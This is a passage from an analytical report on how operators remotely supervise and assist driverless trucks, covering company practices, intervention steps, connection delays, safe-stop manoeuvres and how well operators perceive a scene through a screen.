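The specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. They average 42 hours a week, so Aurora needs four of them to staff one workstation for all 168 hours of the week, plus cover for holidays, sickness and breaks. Aurora tells specialists to leave the workstation during breaks, so someone else has to take over each time.

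It is hard to stay alert while waiting twelve hours for requests. Aurora trains its specialists to manage fatigue, lets them take time off for it, and promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports being tired. It also limits personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the room to prevent distraction, but on a quiet night these limits could make it harder to stay awake.

Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and it links each session to the specialist's user ID. It reviews sessions to improve the software and its policies. If a truck crashes during a session, Aurora's safety organisation has to analyse the crash. An investigator could then compare what the specialist advised with what the truck did, if Aurora released the recording.

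Interiano did not disclose how many specialists Aurora employs, how often trucks request help or how many trucks each specialist supports. When Markey asked how often sessions occur, Interiano said only that it "varies" and offered to brief the senator privately on commercially sensitive details. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot tell how busy the specialists are.

Repairs still need somebody at the truck. On the long route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, a central repair team could take most of a day to reach some places by road, so local breakdown services will probably matter more there than on the route to Houston.

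### Bot Auto and the word "humanless"

Bot Auto, a Houston company founded in 2023, carries freight for customers in its own driverless trucks. In the first half of 2026, one of them took a commercial load 230 miles overnight from a truck park in Houston to Hutchins, just south of Dallas. It drove mostly on Interstate 45 but also on side streets with traffic lights. Xiaodi Hou, the chief executive, told Fox News that the trip had no safety driver, observer or remote operator. The load was an ordinary booking through the freight broker Ryan Transportation, according to CCJ's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem*.

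Bot Auto calls this the first "fully humanless" commercial load on a US public highway. TuSimple ran a truck with no one aboard in Arizona in 2021, but that was a test run, while Aurora's first commercial trip had its chief executive in the back seat.

In 2025, after an earlier test run in Houston, Hou defined "humanless" as having no human in either row of seats or "behind a remote joystick", as The Robot Report quoted him. His later, more precise definition is that keeping the truck safe must not require anyone to notice, decide or react within one minute. Staff may still watch the trip, which he compared to a control tower monitoring an aeroplane without flying it. If the truck meets conditions it cannot handle, it has to slow down and reach a safe state by itself, and people can help afterwards.

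By this definition, a truck can be humanless even if people support it remotely, as Bot Auto's remote assistants do. In August 2026 the company promised to keep these assistants in the United States. According to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*, they talk to police and emergency crews and can take "limited vehicle actions" during an incident, but they do not drive. Depending on what those actions are, their work may well be remote assistance as SAE International defines it.

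Bot Auto therefore differs less from other companies than the word implies. Fox News contrasts it with companies that rely on "hidden human support", yet Aurora also requires its trucks to stay safe if no specialist answers. An Aurora truck with an empty cab could probably meet Hou's one-minute test too, if Aurora's account is right. Hou's definition usefully adds a time limit, which a regulator could check against a company's design.

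Far less is known about how Bot Auto's supervision works from day to day. Its guide for emergency crews, filed in Texas, covers what is unusual about its trucks and leaves firefighting and rescue to existing procedures for commercial vehicles. Hou said the company could already repeat the Houston to Dallas trip, but on 1 June Bot Auto (2026) still listed more humanless trips and more routes among its aims for the year. One successful load shows that the truck could make the trip, but gives little indication of how much help a fleet would need over hundreds of trips, including those on which something breaks.

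### Einride's truck without a cab

In September 2026 the Swedish company Einride and the supermarket chain Lidl put an electric truck with no cab into regular service in Germany. It carries goods on public roads between a Lidl distribution centre and a shop, with nobody aboard, under a permit from the federal motor transport authority. According to Reuters, the companies describe it as the first cabless autonomous truck in regular service on the country's public roads. They want to extend the route to several stops. *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads* (Salisbury, 2026) classes it as a Level 4 vehicle, like the American trucks.

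Einride's truck has no cab, which limits what people can do when something goes wrong. Aurora could respond to PACCAR's request by moving an observer into the driver's seat, but Einride does not have that option. A mechanic also can't climb in after a fault and drive the truck away, so recovery crews will have to tow it unless they can control it some other way. Einride therefore depends more on its remote staff and on whoever goes out to the truck, but Reuters does not identify either.

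The operation may be easy to support while it has only one truck and one route. A technician could wait at the distribution centre, and staff at both ends know when to expect the delivery. The planned round would involve more stops and more people who have never dealt with a driverless truck.

### Volvo's trucks with safety drivers

Volvo Autonomous Solutions removed the safety drivers from its trucks at the Brønnøy quarry in 2023 but still uses them in its highway trucks in the United States. This fleet of about 20 trucks carries freight daily between Dallas and Houston, Fort Worth and El Paso, and Dallas and Oklahoma City, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*. The company plans to remove the drivers in the first quarter of 2027 and to have more than 300 trucks by the end of that year.

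Volvo's trucks use Aurora's automated driving system, so between Dallas and Houston the same system has run without a safety driver in Aurora's fleet and with one in Volvo's. A good driving system evidently isn't enough to remove the safety driver. The truck also needs brakes, steering and power that keep working after a failure, and its maker has to be satisfied that they do. FreightWaves does not report which of these Volvo is waiting for.

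Volvo is preparing for breakdowns before it removes the drivers. Its dealers along the routes form a service network meant to keep the trucks available. Sasko Cuklev, who leads Volvo's on-road business, said that the industry does not talk enough about this. On the Oklahoma City route, the trucks drive into customers' premises instead of stopping at a terminal near the highway. That saves a transfer to another truck, but customers' staff will have to work around a truck with no driver to talk to.

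The table compares the deployments by their latest available figures.

| Deployment | Roads | Trucks with nobody aboard | Who runs the trucks | Who watches or helps remotely | Who goes out to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kodiak and Atlas | Private oilfield roads, shared with other traffic | 37 delivered by the end of September 2026 (company figure) | Atlas, which owns and dispatches them | Staff in Kodiak's command centre | Field crews |
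| Aurora | Highways and surface streets, mainly in Texas | About 30 in October 2026, some perhaps with an observer | Aurora | Its specialists in Coppell and Pittsburgh, when a truck requests help | Aurora's staff and, increasingly, ordinary breakdown services |
| Bot Auto | Interstate 45 and streets at either end | One commercial load announced; fleet size unknown | Bot Auto | Its remote assistants in the United States | Unknown |
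| Einride and Lidl | Public roads between a distribution centre and a shop in Germany | 1 in September 2026 | Einride and Lidl; owner unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Volvo Autonomous Solutions | Highways in Texas and to Oklahoma City | None; about 20 trucks with safety drivers in June 2026 | Volvo Autonomous Solutions | Safety driver aboard; remote staff unknown | Volvo dealers along the routes |

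## What happens when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot resolve?

When a driverless truck cannot resolve a situation, it slows or stops and requests help from its operations centre. In most designs, operators there can only give advice, which the onboard system checks before it acts. Operators can also drive Kodiak's trucks remotely at low speed.

Truck companies publish little about individual interventions. Robotaxi companies, which answered the same questions from Senator Markey as Aurora did, have disclosed more about how quickly operators reply and when they may move a vehicle themselves.

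### An intervention, step by step

An intervention begins when the automated driving system detects that it has reached its limits. Developers define *triggers* in advance, such as an object that the software can't classify or unexpected equipment in the lane. A sensitive trigger produces many unnecessary requests for help. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, accepts this, and its cars send requests even in some situations that they could confidently handle alone. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, told Senator Markey that the onboard system resolves the vast majority of these requests before anyone answers.

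A vehicle that fails to recognize when it needs help is more dangerous than one that does. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, described such a vehicle as "driving confused without realizing it" in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*.

After the trigger, the vehicle slows or stops. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned*, studied operations centres for the research organisation MITRE. Developers told them that vehicles request, receive and act on help at a complete stop. That is reasonable in a car park, but a truck that stops suddenly on a highway could cause a crash. Rudin and colleagues suggest a "soft stop" instead, in which the truck requests help and slows gradually while it waits, so other traffic can move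 around it. If no answer arrives within a safe period, it pulls over and sends another request.

The request for help includes camera views, a description of the problem and often a proposed solution. The operator needs to understand it quickly, so Rudin and colleagues recommend putting the important information in one window, with a clear statement of what is wrong. They base this partly on two airliner crashes, in 2018 and 2019, in which alerts scattered around the cockpit added to the crews' workload.

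Some centres give each operator a fixed set of vehicles. Others put requests in a queue for the next free operator, who starts with no knowledge of the scene. Waymo uses a common pool and matches each request with someone certified to handle that kind of problem. Checking whether a car is clean takes less training than working out a path around an obstacle. A specialist team deals with collisions and the police.

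The operator studies the scene and answers. According to McNamara, Waymo's operators answer a request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the data takes to travel both ways. Truck companies have not published a comparable figure. Judging whether a long trailer will fit through a gap may well take longer than judging it for a car.

The onboard system then compares the answer with what its sensors currently detect. It can follow, adjust, delay or refuse the suggestion. In one Waymo example, an operator suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the operator proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so. Shi and colleagues explain that German law requires a Level 4 vehicle to verify any manoeuvre its remote supervisor suggests, and allows it to refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger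 somebody.

The operator also has to know how the vehicle responded to the guidance. Rudin and colleagues want the screen to show unambiguously whether the vehicle can accept guidance, is acting on it, or has failed to find a safe way to do so. Otherwise, an operator might mistake a cautious pause for a lost message and send a second, conflicting instruction. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the vehicle stays put and a field crew goes to it.

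Finally, the company logs the session. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, turns badly handled sessions into simulations for retraining its operators. Motional, a robotaxi developer, uses the paths that operators review to train its driving software. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, compared with about 6% now. Because these are shares of the total, they show that the software got better at passing obstacles relative to other problems, but not how much the number of requests fell.

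Outsiders rarely see these logs. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, believes companies hide how often operators step in because the numbers would show how limited their systems are. Koopman regards frequent requests as a cost problem for the company rather than a safety problem. A low number would be hard to interpret on its own, since a system that rarely requests help may be very capable or may be failing to detect its own mistakes.

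### The forms of help, from least to most direct

Rudin and colleagues divide remote assistance into three types. In an *approval*, the vehicle offers one or more options and the operator confirms or selects one. In an *input*, the operator supplies the solution, for example by drawing a path. In a *request*, the operator starts the exchange, for example by telling the vehicle to stop. The table lists these types alongside Shi and colleagues' test of whether the operator's input enters the software at the sensing, planning or acting stage.

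| Form of help | Example | Type of interaction | Where the input enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming an object | The shape ahead is a shadow | Approval, or input if the operator supplies the label | Sensing |
| Approving a manoeuvre | Pass a parked van by the path the truck has proposed | Approval | Planning |
| Drawing a path or changing the route | Set points for the truck to follow around roadworks | Input, or request if the operator starts it | Planning |
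| Ordering a stop or a release | Pull over, or continue after a check | Request | Usually planning |
| Remote driving | Steer through a customer's yard | Outside the three types, which cover assistance only | Acting |

Approvals are the easiest for the vehicle to check, because its own software has already planned the manoeuvre, but they help only if one of the proposed options is good. An input lets the operator add a solution the software did not produce. For instance, Motional's operators can suggest two consecutive lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area, where the car might otherwise wait for the traffic to clear.

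An operator who learns from one truck's request that a road is closed can mark it as an area to avoid, so that every later truck avoids the same problem. Shi and colleagues also describe a proposed category called "remote intervention", which includes ordering a safe stop and using the vehicle's horn or lights. The Interstate 45 trucks cannot sound their horns autonomously. Letting an operator do it remotely would partly make up for this, but only when the operator was already watching.

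Ordering a movement can be hard to distinguish from driving. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained operator prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. McNamara says that nobody has used it outside training and that Waymo does not use remote driving. Under Shi and colleagues' test, using the tool counts as assistance if the car's planning software processes the prompt, and as driving if the prompt goes straight to the controllers, however slowly the car moves.

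### Advice only, or a remote driver as well?

Aurora's advice-only design follows an industry guideline, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of companies within SAE's industry arm, wrote it to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. Interiano writes that Aurora led the effort to define the terms. The guideline describes how a vehicle collects data, which triggers might prompt a request and how the operator responds. According to SAE Update (2024), all members must agree before the consortium publishes a best practice, so the document reflects what its members could accept rather than what an independent regulator would demand.

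Companies can claim to follow the guideline without an outside check, but Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of its centres, looked at training and daily work, and confirmed that the operators were assisting the vehicles, not driving them. In August 2026 the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which covers how companies train, qualify and assess these operators.

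Waabi, another developer of driverless trucks, also limits its remote staff to high-level instructions, such as a new route. They can start a trip and follow its progress. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) argues that no one should rely on a remote system for real-time control, because the network may be slow or fail. Aurora gives similar reasons. At the time, Waabi had run trucks with nobody aboard only on a closed course, so its reasons came from design work rather than experience with driverless freight.

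Kodiak gives its operators more power by letting them control a truck remotely in "certain low-speed and clearly-defined scenarios". Kodiak (2025) announced this function, called *Assisted Autonomy*, in June 2025. It uses equipment from Vay, a Berlin company that specialises in remote driving. The operator holds a commercial driving licence and sits at a Vay station with a steering wheel, pedals and a nearly 360-degree view around the truck (Rogerson, 2025). Kodiak was already using the function when needed for its driverless trucks in the Permian Basin. On its long-haul routes, operators used it to bring trucks in and out of customers' premises.

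Tech.co's *Kodiak And Vay Announce Self-Driving Technology Partnership* reports that Kodiak's system still limits what the operator can do. This resembles *shared control*, in which the vehicle checks each steering or braking command and overrides those that would cause a collision. Assisted Autonomy would still be remote driving under Shi and colleagues' test if the commands that pass the check go directly to the truck's controllers.

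Burnette, Kodiak's chief executive, argues that some situations, such as a police officer's hand signals, will benefit from human help however good the driving system becomes. Tesla lets its operators drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, so that they can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10.

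Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, make the fullest case for remote driving. Their example is a truck that drives between freight terminals, mostly on highways. They argue that advice has to work through the same software that got stuck. If the truck depends on lane markings and several miles of road have none, an adviser can help it past one spot, but a remote driver can drive it the whole way through. They make a similar argument about roadworks, where temporary markings and people holding signs override the permanent markings. But they accept that advice is generally enough at weigh stations and toll stations, where the difficulty is understanding what the staff want.

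Hans works for Vay, and the paper analyzes scenarios without testing trucks or operators. Its strongest case also goes beyond what companies have described, because Hans and Walter want a remote driver to be able to take over while the truck is moving, before it reaches the difficult stretch. Kodiak restricts Assisted Autonomy to low speeds. At Tesla's limit of 10 miles an hour, a remote driver would need 18 minutes to cover three miles of unmarked highway, with faster traffic coming up behind. Remote driving is probably most useful over short distances, in yards, at gates and past small roadworks, where good advice can often solve the problem too.

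German law permits both remote advice and remote driving but regulates them separately. Since 2021 it has provided for a "technical supervisor" who advises Level 4 vehicles. An ordinance allows remote driving on public roads for five years from December 2025.

### One road closure under both designs

Suppose a truck has left the highway and is on a two-lane road to a warehouse. A digger is blocking its lane. There are no cones or signs, and the map shows the road as open. A worker beside the digger is waving the truck into the oncoming lane.

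AutoVision News describes an easier version of this problem from the AVSC guideline. Construction equipment blocks a lane, and temporary lines lead traffic onto the shoulder. The system can detect the lines, but it requests confirmation because vehicles are not normally allowed to drive there. This case is easier because the lines show the route, whereas on the road to the warehouse the only sign of where to go is the worker's gesture.

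With an advice-only design such as Aurora's, the truck would stop before the digger and send the operator a request, perhaps with a proposed path through the oncoming lane. The operator would look at the worker and the road beyond, then approve that path or suggest another. The truck would check that the path was clear and wide enough for its trailer, then follow it slowly. If the software found no safe path, the operator could look for another route, but a long truck may have no room to turn around. It would then have to wait for the digger to move or for a field crew to arrive.

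The worker might change the signal halfway through and hold up a palm. The truck requested help because it could not interpret the wave, so it may not recognize the palm either. The operator would therefore need to keep watching and be ready to order a stop, even though the truck was driving itself.

In Kodiak's design, a licensed truck driver at a Vay station could take over instead. The driver could creep forward, see how the worker reacted and steer around the digger, braking if the worker raised a palm. Nobody would have to turn the worker's gestures into a path for the software to follow. But the driver would have to judge the trailer's clearance from video, and any delay in the connection would also delay the braking. Once past the digger, the driver would hand control back to the truck.

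The worker could also help by calling the operations centre. Kodiak puts a toll-free number on its trucks' side windows, and its staff answer calls day and night. The worker would have to walk up to the truck to read the number, which is safe only if the truck stays still.

### When the answer is wrong

Under the AVSC guideline, remote assistance is not safety-critical. The vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely, and the operator is not there to notice danger and intervene. Rudin and colleagues instead want companies to develop, test and run remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. Their position seems better founded, because the onboard check catches some wrong answers much more reliably than others.

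At the road closure, an operator might approve the path without noticing an approaching car. The truck's sensors should detect the car, and the truck should wait, as Waymo's vehicle did for the cyclist. The same check helps when the operator's pictures are out of date. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its vehicles would not act on advice that conflicted with what was around them.

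A mistake about what the worker meant is harder to catch. The worker may have been waving to a car behind the truck, or telling the truck to back away. The oncoming lane could then be the wrong place to go even if it was empty, for instance because another crew was about to send traffic down it. The truck's sensors would not detect the problem until that traffic appeared, so only the operator or the worker could catch the mistake before then.

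The operator's most dangerous answer may be one that tells the truck to disregard something it has detected. Suppose its sensors pick up a low, dark shape next to the digger, and the operator takes it for a shadow when it is a worker crouching over a pipe. Shi and colleagues warn that such advice can lead a system to ignore a detected object, which weakens its ability to avoid a collision. They say the operator must monitor the vehicle continuously whenever advice takes it outside its operational design domain. The operator's attention is then a safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with calling the work not safety-critical. A developer can reduce the possible harm by limiting the truck's speed near people and objects, which gives the operator more time to notice the mistake and order a stop.

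A remote driver can make all of these mistakes and can also steer badly. The truck may block a command that would cause a collision, but only if its sensors have detected the obstacle. Tesla's operators can begin driving only from a standstill, after the car checks the connection and its own condition. Low speed helps, but at 10 miles an hour a vehicle still travels about 15 feet in a second, far enough to hit somebody standing beside a digger.

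Markey asked each company to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Interiano did not say whether Aurora had had any. McNamara treated the details as confidential, although Waymo publishes the written accounts in the crash reports it files with the federal government.

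## What if the connection fails or nobody answers in time?

A driverless truck has to stay safe on its own at least until a remote operator's answer reaches it. On a highway, a remote operator therefore cannot deal with a hazard that develops within a few seconds. If the connection fails, the truck has to find a reasonable place to stop by itself.

### Three delays

Network delay is the time data takes to travel between the truck and the operations centre. Waiting time lasts until an operator is free to open the request. The operator then needs time to understand the scene and reply.

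Companies have disclosed more about network delay than about the other two. McNamara puts Waymo's median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. May Mobility reports 100 to 140 milliseconds. Delay depends more on the route the data takes than on distance. Waymo's American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Pictures have to reach the centre and the answer has to return to the vehicle, so a full exchange takes about twice these figures.

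A truck at 65 miles an hour covers about 29 metres every second.

| Time | What it could represent | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds | Waymo's one-way delay, American centres | 4 metres |
| 250 milliseconds | Waymo's one-way delay, Philippine centres | 7 metres |
| 500 milliseconds | Pictures to the Philippines and an answer back | 15 metres |
| 2.7 seconds | Average time for a driver in the seat to take over | 79 metres |
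| 10 seconds | A fairly quick remote answer, all three delays included | 290 metres |
| 60 seconds | The minute in which Bot Auto's truck must need no human | 1,740 metres |

The figure of 2.7 seconds comes from a review, cited by Rudin and colleagues, of experiments on drivers of partly automated cars. After an alert, drivers needed between 0.7 and almost 20 seconds to take control. These drivers were already in the car. A remote operator who takes a request from a queue has never seen the road before and will probably need longer, although giving advice is a different task from taking the wheel.

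Waiting time has no natural upper limit, because many simultaneous requests could occupy every operator. Senator Markey asked the companies for their average and longest delays. Waymo gave only typical values, and Aurora gave none. Typical values are little evidence that a truck is safe, because it must be safe even during the longest delay.

### Hazards that no remote operator can avert

Suppose a truck travelling at 65 miles an hour detects something in its lane and requests help. If it keeps its speed for the 10 seconds that the answer takes, it travels 290 metres. If the answer is "stop" and the loaded truck brakes fairly hard, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 105 metres. It would have to detect the object almost 400 metres ahead to stop before reaching it.

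The truck needs a good deal less distance to stop if it slows down while it waits. If it loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, it covers 240 metres in the same 10 seconds and is down to about 43 miles an hour. It can then stop in another 45 metres, for a total of 285. Rudin and colleagues recommend a gradual "soft stop" for this reason.

Many hazards appear much closer than that. A pallet that lands on the road 50 metres ahead leaves less than two seconds to react. The truck cannot stop in that distance, so it has to immediately brake and perhaps steer. Even an operator already watching that truck would lose part of the two seconds to network delay and most of the rest to human reaction time. The same applies when a car cuts in and brakes, a person steps off the shoulder, or a front tyre bursts. More operators or a faster network would not change this. McNamara acknowledges that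 Waymo's requests are not designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

Remote operators can help when the truck gets early warning of a hazard. A lane closure a mile ahead is 55 seconds away at highway speed, which may be long enough for an operator to look at it and suggest another route.

Signal delay is also why companies restrict remote driving to low speeds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 15 metres between the moment the camera captures an image and the moment the operator's steering command arrives, not counting the operator's reaction time. At 10 miles an hour, Tesla's limit, it travels about 2 metres.

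### How a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition

A *minimal risk manoeuvre* brings a vehicle to its minimal risk condition. The truck can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or drive on to a safer place, such as an exit or a rest area. Interiano says an Aurora truck that gets no answer would do something like pull safely off the freeway. Xiaodi Hou of Bot Auto told Fox News that his company's truck would sometimes stop and sometimes continue briefly to a better spot.

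Where the truck stops depends on which of its systems still work. A truck stopping in its lane from 65 miles an hour needs brakes and enough steering to hold the lane for about seven seconds. Reaching the shoulder also requires sensors that can check the next lane and find a gap long enough for the trailer. Driving on to an exit could take several minutes and requires nearly everything that normal driving does. Losing the connection damages none of this equipment, so a truck with no other fault can usually stop in the best of these places, while one with a failing computer may have to stop in its lane.

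This is why a truck with an empty cab needs backups that a conventional truck doesn't. If the hydraulic steering assistance fails in a conventional truck, the driver can still turn the wheel by force. A driverless truck needs a second steering motor, a second way to apply the brakes, and a second computer with enough working sensors to carry out the stop. It also needs a second power supply, because two steering motors on one battery would both stop if the battery failed. Rudin and colleagues cite the two airliner crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a warning about single points of failure. In both, bad data from one sensor triggered an automatic flight control when it was not needed.

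### When stopping is dangerous

Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that reaching a minimal risk condition may still leave an unacceptable level of risk. In an earlier study, Brettin and other researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted. A rear-end collision was likely even when the first car braked no harder than a human would, and they judged this response unsafe.

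A vehicle that stops without hitting anything can also do harm. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 publicly documented incidents, ten with robotaxis and one with a delivery robot. Their sources were news reports, official documents and a hearing in the California legislature, which supplied five incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the vehicle had perceived the situation wrongly, planned badly or carried out its plan badly, and what might have prevented the incident.

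Several robotaxis have obstructed roads while doing roughly what their designers intended. During severe weather in Austin, robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and the police had to deal with them. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten stopped at once in the traffic lanes of a neighbourhood with narrow streets. In Austin in 2026, one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. Tandon and colleagues conclude that the usual approach wrongly assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Emergency crews would find a loaded truck much harder to move than a car.

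Some cases in the collection don't fit its title. One robotaxi drove away from police officers during a stop, and others drove through emergency scenes, so the problem was that they moved. In another case, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then ended up under a robotaxi. Tandon and colleagues blame the robotaxi's sudden stop in their text, but write in their list that it dragged the pedestrian, which a stationary car cannot do. They also call their sample small and incomplete. It contains no trucks or highways, and it doesn't count the stops that prevented a crash. The collection is good evidence that a stop can endanger other people, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

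They want vehicles to understand gestures and spoken instructions, and to get better remote help. Remote help is of little use if the vehicle stopped because it lost its connection, so understanding gestures and speech seems more important here. They cite an experimental system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions.

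### Losing the connection

Companies differ on whether a lost connection should end the trip. In their replies to Markey, Motional and Nuro said their vehicles bring themselves to a safe state. Motional does this partly as a precaution and partly so its staff don't lose track of the fleet. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. Zoox says its robotaxis can operate fully without a connection. Aurora mentions plans for keeping its service going through network disruptions but doesn't describe them.

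Stopping at every interruption would be impractical for a truck on a long rural route with patchy coverage. Rudin and colleagues recommend using several mobile networks, with satellite links as another possibility. When the connection is weak, the truck can send basic data instead of video. They also suggest recording signal strength along the roads so the software can choose routes with better coverage, and stationing recovery crews where they are most likely to be needed. A truck driving between cities on an interstate often has no sensible alternative route, so the other measures probably matter more for freight.

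These measures make interruptions rarer but cannot prevent them all. For example, a crowd of people using their phones can slow the network without warning.

The worst moment to lose the connection is partway through an intervention. The truck in the earlier example has to use the oncoming lane to get past a digger, and it requested help because it could not interpret the worker's signals. If the connection drops when the truck is halfway past, it has to handle the same situation without help while in the oncoming lane.

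Brettin and colleagues describe a paradox in relying on the automated driving system as the backup for a remote operator. The operator is needed only when the system can't handle a situation, such as roadworks, so nobody should count on the system to handle it when the operator is unavailable. Brettin and colleagues propose giving remote operation its own operational design domain, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. This limit applies to both remote advice and remote driving.

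Requiring a vehicle to be able to stop safely without help is less restrictive than it sounds, because stopping safely is easier than completing the trip. In the paper's example, a vehicle can drive itself on a highway in dry weather but not in rain. If it can still stop safely in rain, a remote operator may take it through a shower. In snow it can neither drive itself nor stop safely, so it should not be on the highway then, however good the connection is. At the digger, the truck could enter the oncoming lane only if it could get out again without further help, for example by finishing the path that the operator had already approved.

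The international standard ISO 23793-1 treats the minimal risk manoeuvre as a function of the automated driving system. Brettin and colleagues would prefer a separate system that does nothing else, so that its developers could concentrate on stopping safely in conditions too difficult for normal automated driving. But such a system would still have to interpret its surroundings, and the group admits that it would amount to Level 4 automation. A company that uses remote driving therefore still has to solve the hardest part of building a driverless truck.

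In their paper, they argue for the idea with a worked example, but they have not tested it on vehicles. One of them, Hans, works for Vay, but the proposal would limit where a company like Vay could operate, so his employment is little reason to distrust it.

A late answer can be as troublesome as a missing one. The onboard check should catch many outdated answers, and May Mobility's system also blocks expired commands.

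### Is remote assistance critical to safety?

Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when no specialist answers, and Hou says the vehicle "has to own the first minute". Rudin and colleagues want companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical for now.

Given the arithmetic above, Aurora and Bot Auto's position on unanswered requests is the only defensible one for the first seconds after a request. It is weaker once the truck has stopped, because a missing answer can then affect safety even if the truck behaves exactly as designed. A ten-minute wait on a wide shoulder mainly causes delay, but a truck stopped in a traffic lane or in front of an ambulance puts other people at risk until it moves, and a quick answer could shorten that period.

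Wrong answers are a more serious problem for both companies. Suppose a truck has stopped for a lump of steel in its lane, and the operator mistakes the steel for an empty bag. The truck would have stayed where it was if nobody had answered, but it acts on the operator's answer and drives into the steel. Bot Auto's one-minute rule does not prevent this, because the truck was safe for the whole first minute and the mistake came afterwards. Aurora's requirement about unanswered requests doesn't cover it either.

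The onboard check helps only when the truck can judge the danger independently, for example by measuring the object's height and not driving over anything tall. But the truck requested help because it could not identify the object. Letting that uncertainty override the operator's answer would make the answer useless, while following the answer would mean acting on any mistake the operator made.

Answers that change how the truck interprets its surroundings should therefore count as safety-critical. Rudin and colleagues concede that the line between safety-critical and other work in an operations centre is poorly defined, and that remote assistance may become less critical as driving systems improve. For now, they want companies to test any function that affects safety and include it in the safety case. That would cover the operator's screen, training and procedures as well as the truck.

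Remote supervision would not necessarily require a perfect connection. Under the proposal from Brettin and colleagues, the vehicle can always stop without the connection, which therefore needs only ordinary quality control. A company could then truthfully say that safety does not depend on reaching an operator, while still treating the operator's answers as safety-critical.

Rudin and colleagues suggest measurements that would help settle the matter, including the number of collisions that involve remote assistance and how long a stopped vehicle waits for a response, but little of this data is public.

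## How well can a person judge a situation through a screen?

A remote operator can often recognise what is in front of a stopped truck within seconds. To decide whether the truck may move, the operator must also judge distances, speeds and other people's intentions, which are harder to judge through a screen. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with cars, usually in simulators and with students or ordinary drivers. These experiments are a fair guide to which judgements go wrong, but they do not reliably show how often a trained truck operator would make the same mistakes.

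### What the operator lacks

A driver in the cab feels the truck brake, lean and slip. The driver can also hear a siren before seeing the ambulance, smell hot brakes, and lean forward to see past an obstruction. The remote operator has a flat picture from cameras, some mounted away from where a driver's head would be. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) lists unnatural camera positions and uncertain scale among the things that disturb a remote driver's sense of space.

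Equipment can make up for some of what a remote operator can't hear or feel directly. Hans and Adamy studied cars belonging to Vay, the company that supplies Kodiak's remote driving stations. Vay's operators hear traffic through microphones on the outside of the car, and a graphic on the screen shows how hard the car is braking or accelerating, though a graphic is a weak substitute for feeling a load shift. A remote operator can also see some things that a driver can't, because cameras can cover a truck's blind spots and laser sensors work in the dark.

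The operator also usually lacks the history of the trip, which is known as the *cold start* problem. A driver who reaches roadworks has already passed the warning signs and watched how the car in front got through, but an operator who takes a request from a queue first sees the scene after the truck has run into trouble.

### Three levels of situation awareness

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses the engineer Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator can fail at any of them.

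Suppose a driverless sand truck has stopped behind a pickup on a narrow oilfield road, and a remote operator must decide whether it may pass. The operator may not perceive a man standing in front of the pickup, because the pickup hides him from the cameras. Or the operator may see everything but misunderstand it, assuming the pickup has broken down when its driver is holding back traffic for a wide load. Someone in the sand truck's cab might have seen the wide load's escort vehicle a mile earlier. The operator may also see an oncoming truck but misjudge how soon it will arrive, which is a failure of projection.

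The onboard system has a good chance of catching the misjudged speed, since radar measures speed directly, and it may detect the man once the truck moves far enough to bring him into view. It is much less likely to infer that the pickup is there to stop traffic. The truck therefore depends on the operator most for comprehension, which is also where missing history does the most damage.

### How long it takes to understand a scene

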